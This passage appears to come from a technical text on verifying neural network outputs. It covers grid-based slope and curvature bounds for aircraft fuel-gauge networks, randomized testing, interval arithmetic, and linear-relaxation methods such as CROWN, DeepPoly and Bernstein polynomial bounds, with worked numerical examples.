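A slope bound limits only the difference between a network's outputs at two inputs, so bounding the output itself also requires a known value, which a test provides. The example network f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) returns 0.2995 at x = 0.5, so if its slope never exceeds 3, its output at x = 0.52 must lie within 0.06 of 0.2995. If the tests are close enough together that every input in the domain is near one of them, a finite number of runs bounds the output everywhere.

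Zakrzewski developed this idea for aircraft fuel gauges, whose software has traditionally used look-up tables to describe the shape of a tank. In one of his examples, three coefficients describe the position of the fuel surface and the table returns the quantity of fuel. He wanted to replace the table with a network with one hidden layer. His patent describes two procedures for this case and two more for a network that reads the sensors directly.

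### Bounding one cell at a time

The first procedure finds a value bound in six steps:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each of the n inputs. These limits define the box.
2. Divide the range of each input i into equal intervals of length Δᵢ. This cuts the box into cells with 2ⁿ corners each, and the corners are the test points.
3. Compute a slope bound K from the weights, as in the previous section.
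4. Run the network at every test point.
5. For each cell, take the average ȳ of the outputs at its corners. Inside the cell, the output lies between ȳ − K·D_max and ȳ + K·D_max.
6. Take the smallest of the lower bounds and the largest of the upper bounds over all cells.

D_max is the greatest average distance that any point in the cell can have from the corners. The average distance is largest when the point is itself a corner, which gives

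D_max = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ √(j₁Δ₁² + … + jₙΔₙ²),

where the sum runs over all ways of setting each jᵢ to 0 or 1. With a single input, one corner is at distance 0 and the other at distance Δ, so D_max is Δ/2.

Step 5 follows from the slope bound. If a corner with output y is at distance D from x, then f(x) is at most y + K·D and at least y − K·D. Averaging these inequalities over all the corners gives the bounds on the cell.

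Zakrzewski illustrates the case of one input with two cones. Two lines start at the test result at the left end of a cell, one rising with slope K and the other falling with slope −K, and the graph of f cannot leave the cone between them. A second cone opens to the left from the test result at the right end. The graph must stay in the overlap of the two cones, a parallelogram with the two test results at opposite corners. The highest point of the parallelogram is KΔ/2 above the average of the two results, and the lowest is KΔ/2 below it. Either cone alone would allow the output to move by KΔ across the cell, twice as far.

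With more inputs, the averaging is still valid but no longer gives the exact overlap of the cones. Every point of a cell lies within half a diagonal of its nearest corner, so the largest corner value plus K times half the diagonal is another valid upper bound. It is tighter when the corner values are close together. For six inputs with equal steps, half the diagonal is 1.22Δ, while D_max is 1.68Δ.

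For the example network, a step of 0.1 gives 21 test points on [−1, 1]. The highest upper bound comes from the cell between 0.5 and 0.6, where the outputs at the endpoints are 0.2995 and 0.2966. Their average is 0.2980, and with K = 3 the margin is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so f(x) ≤ 0.4481 across the whole interval. This proves the claim f(x) ≤ 0.5, which the crude bound of 2 was too loose to prove, but it is still well above the true maximum of 0.3003.

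The procedure also gives a safe result for the network g, whose narrow bump lies between the test points. All 21 outputs are practically zero, but the weights of g give a slope bound of 500 and so a margin of 25. The tests still miss the bump, but the margin is too wide to rule it out.

### Why curvature gives a smaller margin

If the margin is too large, Zakrzewski proposes reducing the step and running the procedure again, reusing old test results where possible. Halving the step halves the margin KΔ/2. A curvature bound K′ does better, because the part of the margin that depends on K′ shrinks with the square of the step.

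If the two test results for a cell are equal, a slope bound alone still allows the output to climb at full slope to the middle of the cell and descend at full slope on the other side. A curvature bound rules out that sharp turn. The slope is zero at the highest point, so if that point is in the middle, the slope at either end is at most K′Δ/2. The average slope on the way up is at most K′Δ/4 over a distance of Δ/2, so the output rises by at most K′Δ²/8. When the test results differ, the same limit applies to the height of the curve above the straight line between them.

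Zakrzewski's own curvature formula also uses the gradients at the corners. For each cell, the upper bound is

ȳ + G_max·D_max + ½K′·D⁽²⁾_max,

where G_max is the steepest rise at any corner in a direction leading into the cell, and D⁽²⁾_max = ½ΣΔᵢ² is the greatest average squared distance to the corners. The lower bound subtracts the last term and uses G_min, the smallest such slope, in place of G_max. Near a peak the gradients are small, so the G_max term shrinks with the square of the step as well. On a steep part of the curve it shrinks only in proportion to the step, but there it mostly makes up the difference between the average of the corners and the highest corner.

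He also suggests calculating a separate slope bound for each cell. The table below compares these options on the example network, with every bound rounded up.

| What the bound uses | Step 0.1 (21 points) | Step 0.05 (41 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope bound of 3 in every cell | 0.4481 | 0.3748 |
| Slope bound recalculated for each cell | 0.3905 | 0.3419 |
| Gradients at the corners and a curvature bound of 3.85 | 0.3146 | 0.3035 |
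| Largest test result plus K′Δ²/8, with K′ = 3.85 | 0.3043 | 0.3012 |

With 21 points, the last method has a margin of less than 0.005. To reach the same margin with a slope bound of 3, an engineer would need about 600 points.

The last method also extends to more than one input. The straight line becomes the surface that a look-up table would give by interpolating the corner values, and the margin becomes K′ΣΔᵢ²/8. This is half of the curvature term in Zakrzewski's formula, and it needs no gradients. Neither method works for ReLU networks, because of their kinks. A large K′ can also cancel the advantage on a coarse grid. For g, K′ is about 192,000, so the margin at a step of 0.1 is 240, almost ten times the margin from the slope bound.

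### Bounding the difference from a look-up table

The second procedure bounds the error e(x) = f(x) − φ(x), where φ is the table that the network replaces. The simplest approach is to compute the error at each grid point and add a margin for how much it can grow between points. In his 2001 paper, Zakrzewski bases this margin on the sum of the greatest growth rates of f and φ, because one function might rise while the other falls.

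This bound can be very loose. Suppose a table stores the example network's values at the 21 grid points and interpolates linearly between them. The error is zero at the grid points, and its true maximum between them is about 0.003. The table's steepest slope is 0.98. Adding the network's slope bound of 3 and multiplying by half the grid step guarantees only that the error is at most 0.199. Adding the slopes allows for the two functions moving in opposite directions, but they actually rise and fall together.

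The patent therefore works with the gradient of the error. It first aligns the grid with the table, so that every cell lies within one cell of the table. This matters because a table generally has kinks where its cells meet, but is smooth inside them. The table's gradient at each corner follows exactly from the differences between neighbouring entries. Its curvature follows from the differences between those gradients, and with one input it is zero. The second procedure then applies the curvature formula to the error:

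ē + G_min·D_max − ½(K′_f + K′_φ)·D⁽²⁾_max ≤ f(x) − φ(x) ≤ ē + G_max·D_max + ½(K′_f + K′_φ)·D⁽²⁾_max.

Here ē is the average error at the corners, K′_f and K′_φ are the curvature bounds of the network and the table, and G_min and G_max now describe the slope of the error. As before, the extremes over all cells bound the error on the whole box.

For the example table, this guarantees an error of at most 0.0159, a bound more than twelve times tighter than the growth rates alone give. The straight-line argument lowers the bound to 0.0049. On an aligned grid, interpolating between the corners reproduces the table exactly, so the error is at most the largest corner error plus K′_f·ΣΔᵢ²/8. Calculating this requires neither the gradients nor the curvature of the table.

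*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extended slope bounds to polynomial networks with several layers, trained to replace look-up tables in flight control. The neurons of such a network compute polynomials instead of tanh, which makes the limits of the box more important. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, but the slope of z² is at most 2 on [−1, 1] and reaches 20 on [−10, 10], so a polynomial network generally has no slope bound that holds for all inputs. At the time, the US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying a software tool based on these methods for verifying flight-control networks.

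### A network that reads noisy sensors

A fuel gauge can also estimate the fuel directly from sensor readings, without a table. This creates two problems for a grid of test points. Several sensors respond to the same fuel, so their readings are correlated and most combinations in a box of readings can never occur. Also, no table gives the right answer for a set of noisy readings.

Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, solves both problems by laying the grid over the physical state x of the tank instead of the readings. The patent describes the same method in more detail. In one example, the state consists of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. These quantities can vary independently, so a box describes their range well. For each state, a simulation computes the correct fuel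 quantity φ(x) and the readings ψ(x) that ideal sensors would give, such as pressures and the travel times of ultrasonic pulses.

The network applied to ideal readings is the combined function F(x) = f(ψ(x)), defined on the box of states. Zakrzewski stores both φ and ψ as look-up tables, so the earlier procedures apply to F once its constants are known. The chain rule gives them:

K_F = K_f · K_ψ and K′_F = K_f · K′_ψ + K′_f · K_ψ².

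The second constant has two parts because F can be nonlinear for two reasons. The sensor readings can change nonlinearly with the state, which the network passes on to its output, and the network's output can change nonlinearly with the readings.

Real sensors add noise ζ to the readings. If each component of the noise has known limits, the length of the noise vector is at most some ζ_max, and the noise can move the output by at most K_f·ζ_max. The third procedure adds this amount to the value bound of F, and the fourth adds it to the error bound. For the example network, with a slope bound K_f of 3 and a sensor error ζ_max of 0.01, this adds 0.03. A tighter slope bound reduces this amount, but a finer grid does not. Any further reduction requires better sensors or a flatter network.

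This worst-case calculation ignores how likely each noise value is. K_f must also hold for the noisy readings, which ψ alone might never produce. The global slope bound holds for them, but a bound recalculated for a small cell would have to allow for the noise first.

### The table or the simulation as the standard

Zakrzewski argues that a network can be certified like a table if the two are shown to be equivalent, which he takes to mean that the error bounds are close enough to zero. This test is practical because it replaces an open question about neural networks with a number that an engineer can compare with a tolerance.

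However, the guarantee is only relative to the table. If the network is within 1 kg of the table and the table is within 5 kg of the real fuel quantity, the network may be wrong by as much as 6 kg. Comparing the network with the table cannot reveal an error they share. The network can also match the table's values closely without matching its slopes. Within one cell, an interpolated table changes at a constant rate along each axis, while a network that stays within 0.01 of it could still ripple up and down. This matters if later software calculates a rate of fuel use from the output.

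The guarantee for the sensor-reading network is relative to the simulation. Zakrzewski acknowledges that if the simulation is inaccurate, so is a network trained on its data. He suggests widening the noise limits until they cover every possible difference between real and simulated readings, and says that certification may also require approving the simulation and the physical sensors. Wider limits allow for errors in the simulated readings ψ but don't correct errors in the simulated fuel quantity φ.

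The stored tables only approximate the simulation's equations. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, did without the tables. They enclosed each nonlinear function in the sensor model between piecewise linear limits, combined these with a ReLU network in a single optimisation problem, and used a solver to find the largest error. Because the limits enclose the true function, the result is a valid upper bound for the sensor model itself. They demonstrated the method on an aircraft fuel gauge and on a robot that estimates its position in a room from its distances to two beacons. For the robot, they proved that the error never exceeds 3.95 feet in one direction and 3.96 feet in the other, as long as the noise in each distance stays within three standard deviations. Under the noise distribution they assumed, this covers 99.46% of cases.

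The reference can be another network as well as a table or a simulation. *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* bounds the worst-case error over a whole input set and applies the idea to compression, where a small network has to reproduce a larger one.

### How the grid grows with the number of inputs

With 21 points per input, n inputs need 21ⁿ tests, so the method is practical only for a few inputs. In the 2004 patent application *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, Zakrzewski estimated the computing time for a 2 GHz processor that evaluates the network and its reference 20 million times a second. The times below for five and six inputs follow from the same rate.

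| Inputs | Test points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 6 | 86 million | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

Even a computer a thousand times faster would need more than 400 million years for 20 inputs. His fuel-gauging grids typically had one million to ten million points, which is easily manageable. But some networks also receive delayed copies of each signal to account for its recent history, and every delay adds another input.

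The same step also gives a weaker guarantee when there are more inputs, because the corners of a cell are further apart. With a slope bound of 3 and a step of 0.1, the margin is 0.15 in one dimension and 0.505 in six. Reducing it to 0.15 on the box [−1, 1]⁶ requires 69 points per input, or about 1.1 × 10¹¹ tests in total, which would take an hour and a half at Zakrzewski's rate.

A curvature bound helps most in reducing the margin further. With six inputs, making the margin ten times smaller under a slope bound requires a step ten times smaller and so a million times as many tests. Under a curvature bound, the margin shrinks with the square of the step, so a thousand times as many tests are enough. The number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and most tests in a uniform grid fall in cells where the output is far from any limit. A later section describes methods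 that divide only the unresolved cells.

### Random inputs instead of a grid

In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004), Zakrzewski himself responded to this growth by replacing the guaranteed bound on the output with a probabilistic test. The engineer fixes the permitted output limits in advance and estimates the probability p that a randomly chosen input produces an output outside them. To do this, the engineer draws M inputs independently, runs the network on each, and rejects the network if any output lies outside the limits.

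Suppose that all M results are inside. If p were at least ε, the chance of seeing no failure would be at most (1 − ε)ᴹ. Choosing M so that this is no more than a small number δ gives

M ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)), or roughly ln(1/δ)/ε.

The engineer can then state with confidence 1 − δ that p is below ε. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, so a network with 200 inputs needs no more samples than one with two, although each run takes longer.

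For ε = δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ samples, which would take less than six hours on one processor at one microsecond each. The Chernoff bound, a general formula that allows for any number of failures, requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples. That is about 10¹⁹ samples, which would take more than 300,000 years. Zakrzewski improves on this by considering only the case of no failures, the only result that would lead to approval.

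The confidence in the statement that p is below ε describes how rarely a bad network would pass the test, not the probability that a network which passed is good. Calculating that probability requires assuming beforehand how likely each value of p is. Zakrzewski shows that if all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely before testing, the expected value of p after M successes is 1/(M + 2), and nearly the same M as before makes the probability that p exceeds ε smaller than δ. He considers this assumption conservative because training normally produces networks that rarely fail.

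Aviation requirements often limit failures per flight hour rather than per run. A gauge that updates ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per run (Zakrzewski's application gives a value ten times higher). With δ still at 10⁻⁹, testing this limit would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, or 24 years at a microsecond each.

Zakrzewski points out that one wrong output might do no harm if later software filters it out. If the system fails only after three wrong outputs in a row, and these errors are independent, then an error probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per run is low enough, and about 700,000 samples can establish it. But he notes that the errors are not independent. The state of a fuel tank barely changes in a tenth of a second, so similar inputs will probably follow one that produces a wrong output. The realistic requirement lies somewhere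 between those for independent and fully dependent errors, and finding it takes a model of how the inputs change over time.

A small failure probability can also hide a region where the network always fails. Suppose the network exceeds its limits throughout a region one-fiftieth as wide as the box along each of six inputs. This region fills only 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the box, and 2 × 10¹⁰ uniform random samples would all miss it about one time in four. The conclusion that p is below 10⁻⁹ would be correct, but the network would still give a wrong answer every time the aircraft entered the region. A valid bound computed from a grid holds over the whole box, so it could not miss this region.

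The most serious difficulty with the method is that how often the aircraft enters the region depends on how it is used. The probability p applies only to the distribution from which the samples came. If some combination of inputs occurs a hundred times more often in service than in the test, so do failures at that combination. Sidrane and colleagues object that even a slightly wrong distribution undermines the safety claim. That seems too strong, since a distribution that is nowhere wrong by more than a factor of two can at most double p. But engineers rarely know the frequency of unusual states to within a factor of two, and those are the states where training data are likely to be sparse.

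Zakrzewski expected certification authorities to resist a statistical method, and he defended it by pointing out that aerospace engineers already use random simulation to check control algorithms that are too complicated to analyse. The difference between a simulation and the real aircraft is usually known only statistically, so he argued that a further uncertainty of 10⁻⁹ would add to the existing uncertainty without changing its nature. He also compared the network to a sensor, whose occasional wrong readings engineers already treat as noise.

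The comparison with a sensor is the weakest of these arguments. Random noise in a sensor differs from one reading to the next, so repeating the measurement helps, but a fixed network repeats the same error whenever it receives the same input. The argument about modelling error is stronger because it also applies to the grid method, where even a guaranteed bound on the difference from a simulation doesn't remove the simulation's own error. For a network with five or six smooth inputs, though, a grid with a curvature bound may take only seconds to run and needs no assumption about how often each input occurs. The random method is most useful when there are too many inputs for a grid and the engineer has good evidence of how often each state arises.

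## Carrying ranges and linear bounds through the layers

Every extra input multiplies the number of tests in a grid. Another family of methods carries the whole input domain through the network layer by layer, without testing individual points. For each neuron, these methods compute a range, or a pair of formulas, that encloses every value the neuron can take. One such calculation covers the entire domain, however many inputs the network has, but the bounds can be very loose.

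### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method is the interval arithmetic that earlier bounded the example network's slope, now applied to its output. Suppose each value xⱼ entering a neuron lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. This gives

z_up = b + Σ₊ wⱼuⱼ + Σ₋ wⱼlⱼ and z_lo = b + Σ₊ wⱼlⱼ + Σ₋ wⱼuⱼ,

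where Σ₊ runs over the positive weights and Σ₋ over the negative ones. For a whole layer it is easier to use the centre c and the half-widths r of the box. The layer moves the centre to Wc + b and changes the half-widths to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

Tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU never decrease, so if a neuron uses one of them as its activation function γ and its weighted sum lies in [z_lo, z_up], its output lies in [γ(z_lo), γ(z_up)]. These output ranges are the next layer's input ranges, and the same two steps, bounding the weighted sums and then applying γ, repeat until the last layer. The neural network literature calls this interval bound propagation. It is sound, and it takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once.

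For the example network f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [−1, 1], the first neuron's output lies within ±0.964 and the second's within ±0.762. The output weights are 1 and −1, so combining these ranges gives a bound on f of about ±(0.964 + 0.762) = ±1.726. The true range is ±0.300. f could reach 1.726 only if x were 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second.

The dependency problem arises because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, illustrate it with x − x, which is always zero. For x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. Rewriting a formula so that each variable occurs only once removes the problem, but they point out that this is impossible for a neural network, where every hidden neuron uses the same inputs.

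The error from interval arithmetic can grow quickly with depth. For example, a layer that turns x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ might be followed by an identical layer. When every ReLU is active, the two layers together return 2x₁ and 2x₂. For inputs in [−1, 1], the true ranges are [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

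Smaller input boxes reduce the error. On [0.5, 0.6], interval arithmetic bounds the example network's output between 0.2245 and 0.3716, while the true range is 0.2966 to 0.3003. Halving a small interval roughly halves the error, just as halving the grid spacing roughly halves the slope bound's margin.

### What no choice of weights can repair

The error depends on the weights, but for some problems no choice of weights makes interval arithmetic accurate enough. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* for three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the output should be negative, positive and negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network can have the right sign within any radius below 1 of every point. However, no feedforward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows interval arithmetic to prove the right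 sign for all of these radii.

The proof starts from the fact that such a network must output zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network has the same value at two inputs, the range that interval arithmetic computes for some interval strictly between them includes that value. So for some radius below 1 around the midpoint, the computed range includes zero and verification fails.

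The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, is a simple case. Within a radius r of zero its true range is [1 − r, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [1 − 2r, 1] because it lets both neurons reach r at once. It can therefore prove the sign only for radii below 0.5. The network

1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9)

does better. It stays at exactly 1 until |x| reaches 0.9 and then falls steeply, and interval arithmetic proves the sign for every radius below 0.95. With weights of 100 and kinks at ±0.99, the limit rises to 0.995. So for any single radius below 1, some network passes. The theorem excludes only a network that passes for all of them, and getting closer to 1 in this way makes the network steeper.

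Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. They place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, and require the outputs to alternate between exactly −1 and 1. For any radius α up to 1 around each point, interval arithmetic cannot prove all the signs for any one-hidden-layer ReLU network once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.5, the proof fails with nine points. A ReLU neuron keeps rising past its kink, so each new bend in the output needs another neuron to counteract the earlier ones. The neurons' slopes mostly cancel in the network, but interval arithmetic adds up their absolute values.

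The loss comes from the analysis, because for any finite set of labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues also construct a one-hidden-layer ReLU network whose output has the right sign everywhere within any radius of each point below half the smallest spacing. They say their theorems extend to every bounded, nondecreasing activation function, which seems too broad for the one-layer theorem. A sum of steep tanh steps, one halfway between each pair of neighbouring points, is almost flat around every point. If the steps are steep enough, interval arithmetic can prove the signs for any chosen radius below 1 and any number of points.

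Mirman and colleagues offer these limits to explain why provably robust image classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The theorems support this only indirectly. The three-point theorem applies to every architecture, but it concerns radii arbitrarily close to half the spacing, and image benchmarks usually allow much smaller changes. The other theorem covers smaller radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer, and image classifiers have more.

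### Keeping the input in the formula

To avoid the dependency problem, a method must track how each neuron's value depends on the input. A Taylor model does this with a polynomial in the inputs plus an interval that contains the remaining error. At x = 0, the example network has value 0 and slope 1, and the previous curvature bound of 3.85 limits the remainder to ½ × 3.85 × x². The output is therefore within 1.925x² of x.

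On [−0.1, 0.1] the Taylor model gives ±0.120, compared with ±0.298 from interval arithmetic and a true range of about ±0.098. It is tighter than interval arithmetic here because it combines the linear terms 2x and −x into x before computing any range. On [−1, 1], however, it gives ±2.93, which is worse than interval arithmetic's ±1.726.

De Weerdt and colleagues call this remainder blow-up. Adding terms to the polynomial can make it worse on a wide interval, because the same variable appears more times in the higher derivatives, and the dependency problem returns when interval arithmetic bounds them. Their algorithm therefore computes both kinds of bound and keeps the tighter one at each end.

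De Weerdt and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the blow-up. For each hidden neuron, it finds one polynomial below the activation function and one above it, both within the neuron's interval range. Summing these polynomials, weighted by the output weights, gives two polynomials that enclose the network's output. These bounds are never looser than those from interval arithmetic. For tanh networks, they use straight lines as the polynomials.

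They wanted to find the action with the highest predicted reward for a controller that learns by trial and error. They tested batches of 250 randomly generated networks with one hidden layer, searching for each network's maximum by repeatedly splitting the input range. With two or three inputs, the search was faster with straight-line bounds than with Taylor models or interval arithmetic. With one input and few neurons, interval arithmetic was faster because each step took less time.

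### Two lines for every neuron

Nearly ten years later, two methods carried linear bounds through networks with many layers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which uses essentially the same calculation. Both methods enclose each activation function between two lines. This linear relaxation has to hold only over the neuron's range.

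For a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum z lies in [l, u], there are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron returns z, and both lines are z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron returns 0, and both lines are 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Only neurons whose range includes the kink introduce error. The tightest convex enclosure for such a neuron is a triangle with both 0 and z as lower bounds. Singh and colleagues keep only one of these bounds because keeping both could make the number of constraints grow rapidly from layer to layer.

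A small network from their paper shows how the lines combine. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer computes p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂ and applies ReLU to get P and Q. The second computes r = P + Q and s = P − Q and applies ReLU to get R and S. The outputs are y₁ = R + S + 1 and y₂ = S.

The method needs a range for every weighted sum before drawing the lines. Both p and q lie in [−2, 2], so with α = 0 the bounds are 0 ≤ P ≤ ½p + 1 and 0 ≤ Q ≤ ½q + 1. Adding the upper lines gives r ≤ ½(p + q) + 2 = x₁ + 2, so r is at most 3, whereas interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. Since r is never negative, R = r. A similar calculation shows that s lies in [−2, 2], so 0 ≤ S ≤ ½s + 1.

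Backward substitution now starts at the output and replaces one layer at a time until only the inputs are left:

1. In y₁ = R + S + 1, both neurons have positive weights, so their upper lines give y₁ ≤ r + ½s + 2.
2. Substituting r = P + Q and s = P − Q turns the right-hand side into 1.5P + 0.5Q + 2.
3. These weights are also positive, and the upper lines of P and Q give 0.75p + 0.25q + 4.
4. Substituting p and q gives y₁ ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4.
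5. On the box, this is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so y₁ ≤ 5.5.

The true maximum is 5, but interval arithmetic gives 7. Interval arithmetic multiplies and adds ranges, so it cannot combine the two occurrences of P in step 2. Backward substitution can combine them because P is still a variable at that point.

An upper bound uses the lower line for any term with a negative weight. For example, the upper bound on s = P − Q uses the upper line of P but the lower line of Q, because s is larger when Q is smaller. The choice of line depends on the sign of the combined weight after all substitutions so far, which can differ from the sign of the weight in the original network. For a lower bound on the output, the choices are reversed.

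The resulting bound has the form a·x + d, whatever the network's depth. Its maximum over a box with centre c and half-widths rⱼ is a·c + d + Σ|aⱼ|rⱼ, which can be computed without an optimisation solver. Zhang and colleagues give a similar formula for inputs within a given distance of a reference point.

We can also use the formula to prove relations between outputs. Suppose y₁ must always be greater than y₂, for example because a classifier should always choose the first class. S cancels in the subtraction, so y₁ − y₂ = R + 1, which is at least 1 because R is never negative. The separate bounds y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 2 do not prove that y₁ is greater. Verifiers therefore usually add the required comparison as a last layer and bound its output.

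Linear bounds also avoid the limit in the three-point theorem. For 1 − |x| on [−r, r], the upper lines of the two neurons are ½(x + r) and ½(−x + r). They add up to r, so the lower bound is 1 − r, which is the true minimum. Around −2 and 2, no neuron's input range includes its kink, so the bounds are exact there too. Linear bounds therefore prove this network correct for every radius below 1, which interval arithmetic cannot do for any ReLU network.

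For smooth activation functions, tangents and chords of the curve can serve as the bounding lines. On [0.5, 0.6], both tanh curves in the example network bend downwards, so a tangent lies above each curve and the chord joining its ends lies below it. With tangents taken at the midpoint, the output bounds are 0.2956 and 0.3025, a range about 21 times narrower than the one from interval arithmetic. On small intervals, the error shrinks with the square of the width, as the curvature margin does on a grid. The lines are harder to choose when the activation function's input range includes its inflection point, as it does on the whole domain [−1, 1].

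More precise bounds require more computation because the weighted sums in each layer need their own backward substitution through all earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues report that for a network with m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³, so a network twice as deep takes about four times as long to bound. The computation for interval arithmetic grows only as mn².

### Choosing the slope of the lower line

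Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line for ReLU, but the choice affects the final bound. Consider

h(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) on [−1, 1].

On the interval, x + 1 is never negative, so the second neuron returns x + 1 exactly. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives the bound h(x) ≥ (4α − 1)x − 1. The minimum of this bound on the interval is −1 − |4α − 1|, while the true minimum of h is −1, at x = 0.

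| Rule for choosing α | α | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin: same slope as the upper line | 0.5 | −2 |
| CROWN: 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | 1 | −4 |
| DeepPoly: 0 if u ≤ −l, otherwise 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Best value for this network | 0.25 | −1 |

CROWN includes the earlier method Fast-Lin as a special case. CROWN and DeepPoly both choose the lower line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the ReLU graph. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the two candidate lines leave equal areas and the methods differ only in how they break the tie. Interval arithmetic gives −2, so CROWN's choice is worse here than using no lines. A rule that considers each neuron separately cannot find 0.25, because this value depends on the other neuron's slope.

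A program can instead find the best slope by optimisation. The computed bound is a function of α, so the program can calculate its gradient and adjust α as training adjusts a weight. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives α = 0.6 and a bound of −2.4, and the next gives α = 0.2 and a bound of −1.2. The program can stop after any number of steps, because every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. A later version of CROWN, called alpha-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of all the neurons with kinks in their ranges at the same time.

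Adjusting the slopes can't remove every error. In the DeepPoly example, the bound stays at 5.5 for any α, because the backward substitution used only upper lines and the ranges of the weighted sums were already tight enough for those lines. Reducing the bound to the true value of 5 requires either enclosing the neurons more tightly than one pair of lines each allows or splitting the box into smaller parts.

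### Precision and time in published tests

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues compared linear bounds directly with a method based on slope bounds, though their tests are now mainly of historical interest. For MNIST images, they computed the largest change to every pixel that each method could prove would leave a network's answer unchanged. On a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lip, which bounds the slope near each image, certified an average change of 0.0026. Fast-Lin and CROWN, which use linear bounds, certified 0.0082 and 0.0100. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, CROWN's certified change was about 21 times Fast-Lip's.

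CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image on the MNIST network, using one processor core, and about a minute on networks with over 10,000 neurons. Reluplex, an exact method of the time, could need several hours for 300 neurons. CROWN took about 20% longer on tanh networks than on ReLU networks, and the input changes it could certify were about half as large. The networks were trained separately, so the difference may come from the networks as well as from the lines used to bound the activations.

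Curves can enclose an activation function more tightly than lines. In *BERN-NN-IBF*, Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues use polynomials in Bernstein form, where each polynomial is a weighted average of fixed coefficients. The weights change with the input but are never negative and always add up to 1, so the polynomial's value stays between its smallest and largest coefficients. For example, x² − x on [0, 1] has a true range of [−0.25, 0]. Its Bernstein coefficients are 0, −0.5 and 0, which give the range [−0.5, 0], while interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

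For a ReLU neuron whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, their method can use the lower curve z(z − l)/(u − l), which meets the ReLU graph at l, 0 and u. When l = −1 and u = 1, the area between this curve and the graph is 1/6, compared with 1/2 for any lower line αz. But substituting such curves into one another can double the polynomial's degree at each layer, and the original version of the method stored a table of coefficients that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. With 10 gigabytes of memory and 25 neurons per hidden layer, it failed at six inputs. Fatnassi and colleagues store the polynomials as sums of products of one-variable polynomials, which raised the limit to 25 inputs.

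The table compares four methods on six small control networks, using five input boxes of different sizes for each network. It gives the average width of the output range divided by the volume of the input box, so smaller values are better. Symbolic interval analysis is a simpler method that also carries linear formulas through the layers. The program that won the 2023 competition for neural network verifiers used the bound calculation from alpha-CROWN.

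| Control network | Symbolic intervals | alpha-CROWN | Original Bernstein method | BERN-NN-IBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | 3.64 | 1.44 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 9.79 | 8.57 | 9.63 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 8.55 | 15.87 | 8.92 | 7.16 |
| 5 | 53.39 | 77.73 | 54.81 | 42.75 |
| 6 | 2.80 | 3.26 | 3.45 | 2.14 |

BERN-NN-IBF gave the most accurate bounds for only three of the six networks in Fatnassi and colleagues' table, although they write that it always did. It took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on five of the networks and 7.7 seconds on the other. Alpha-CROWN took 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, and symbolic intervals took about 0.01 seconds.

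Alpha-CROWN's bounds were looser than those from symbolic intervals on four of the six networks, which is surprising for a method that optimises its slopes. The boxes were wide, reaching 1 to 3 units either side of zero, so many neurons probably had kinks in their ranges. The number of optimisation steps could also have affected the result. For a network with a few inputs, it may take only seconds to compute several of these bounds and keep the tightest, which is sound because each bound is valid.

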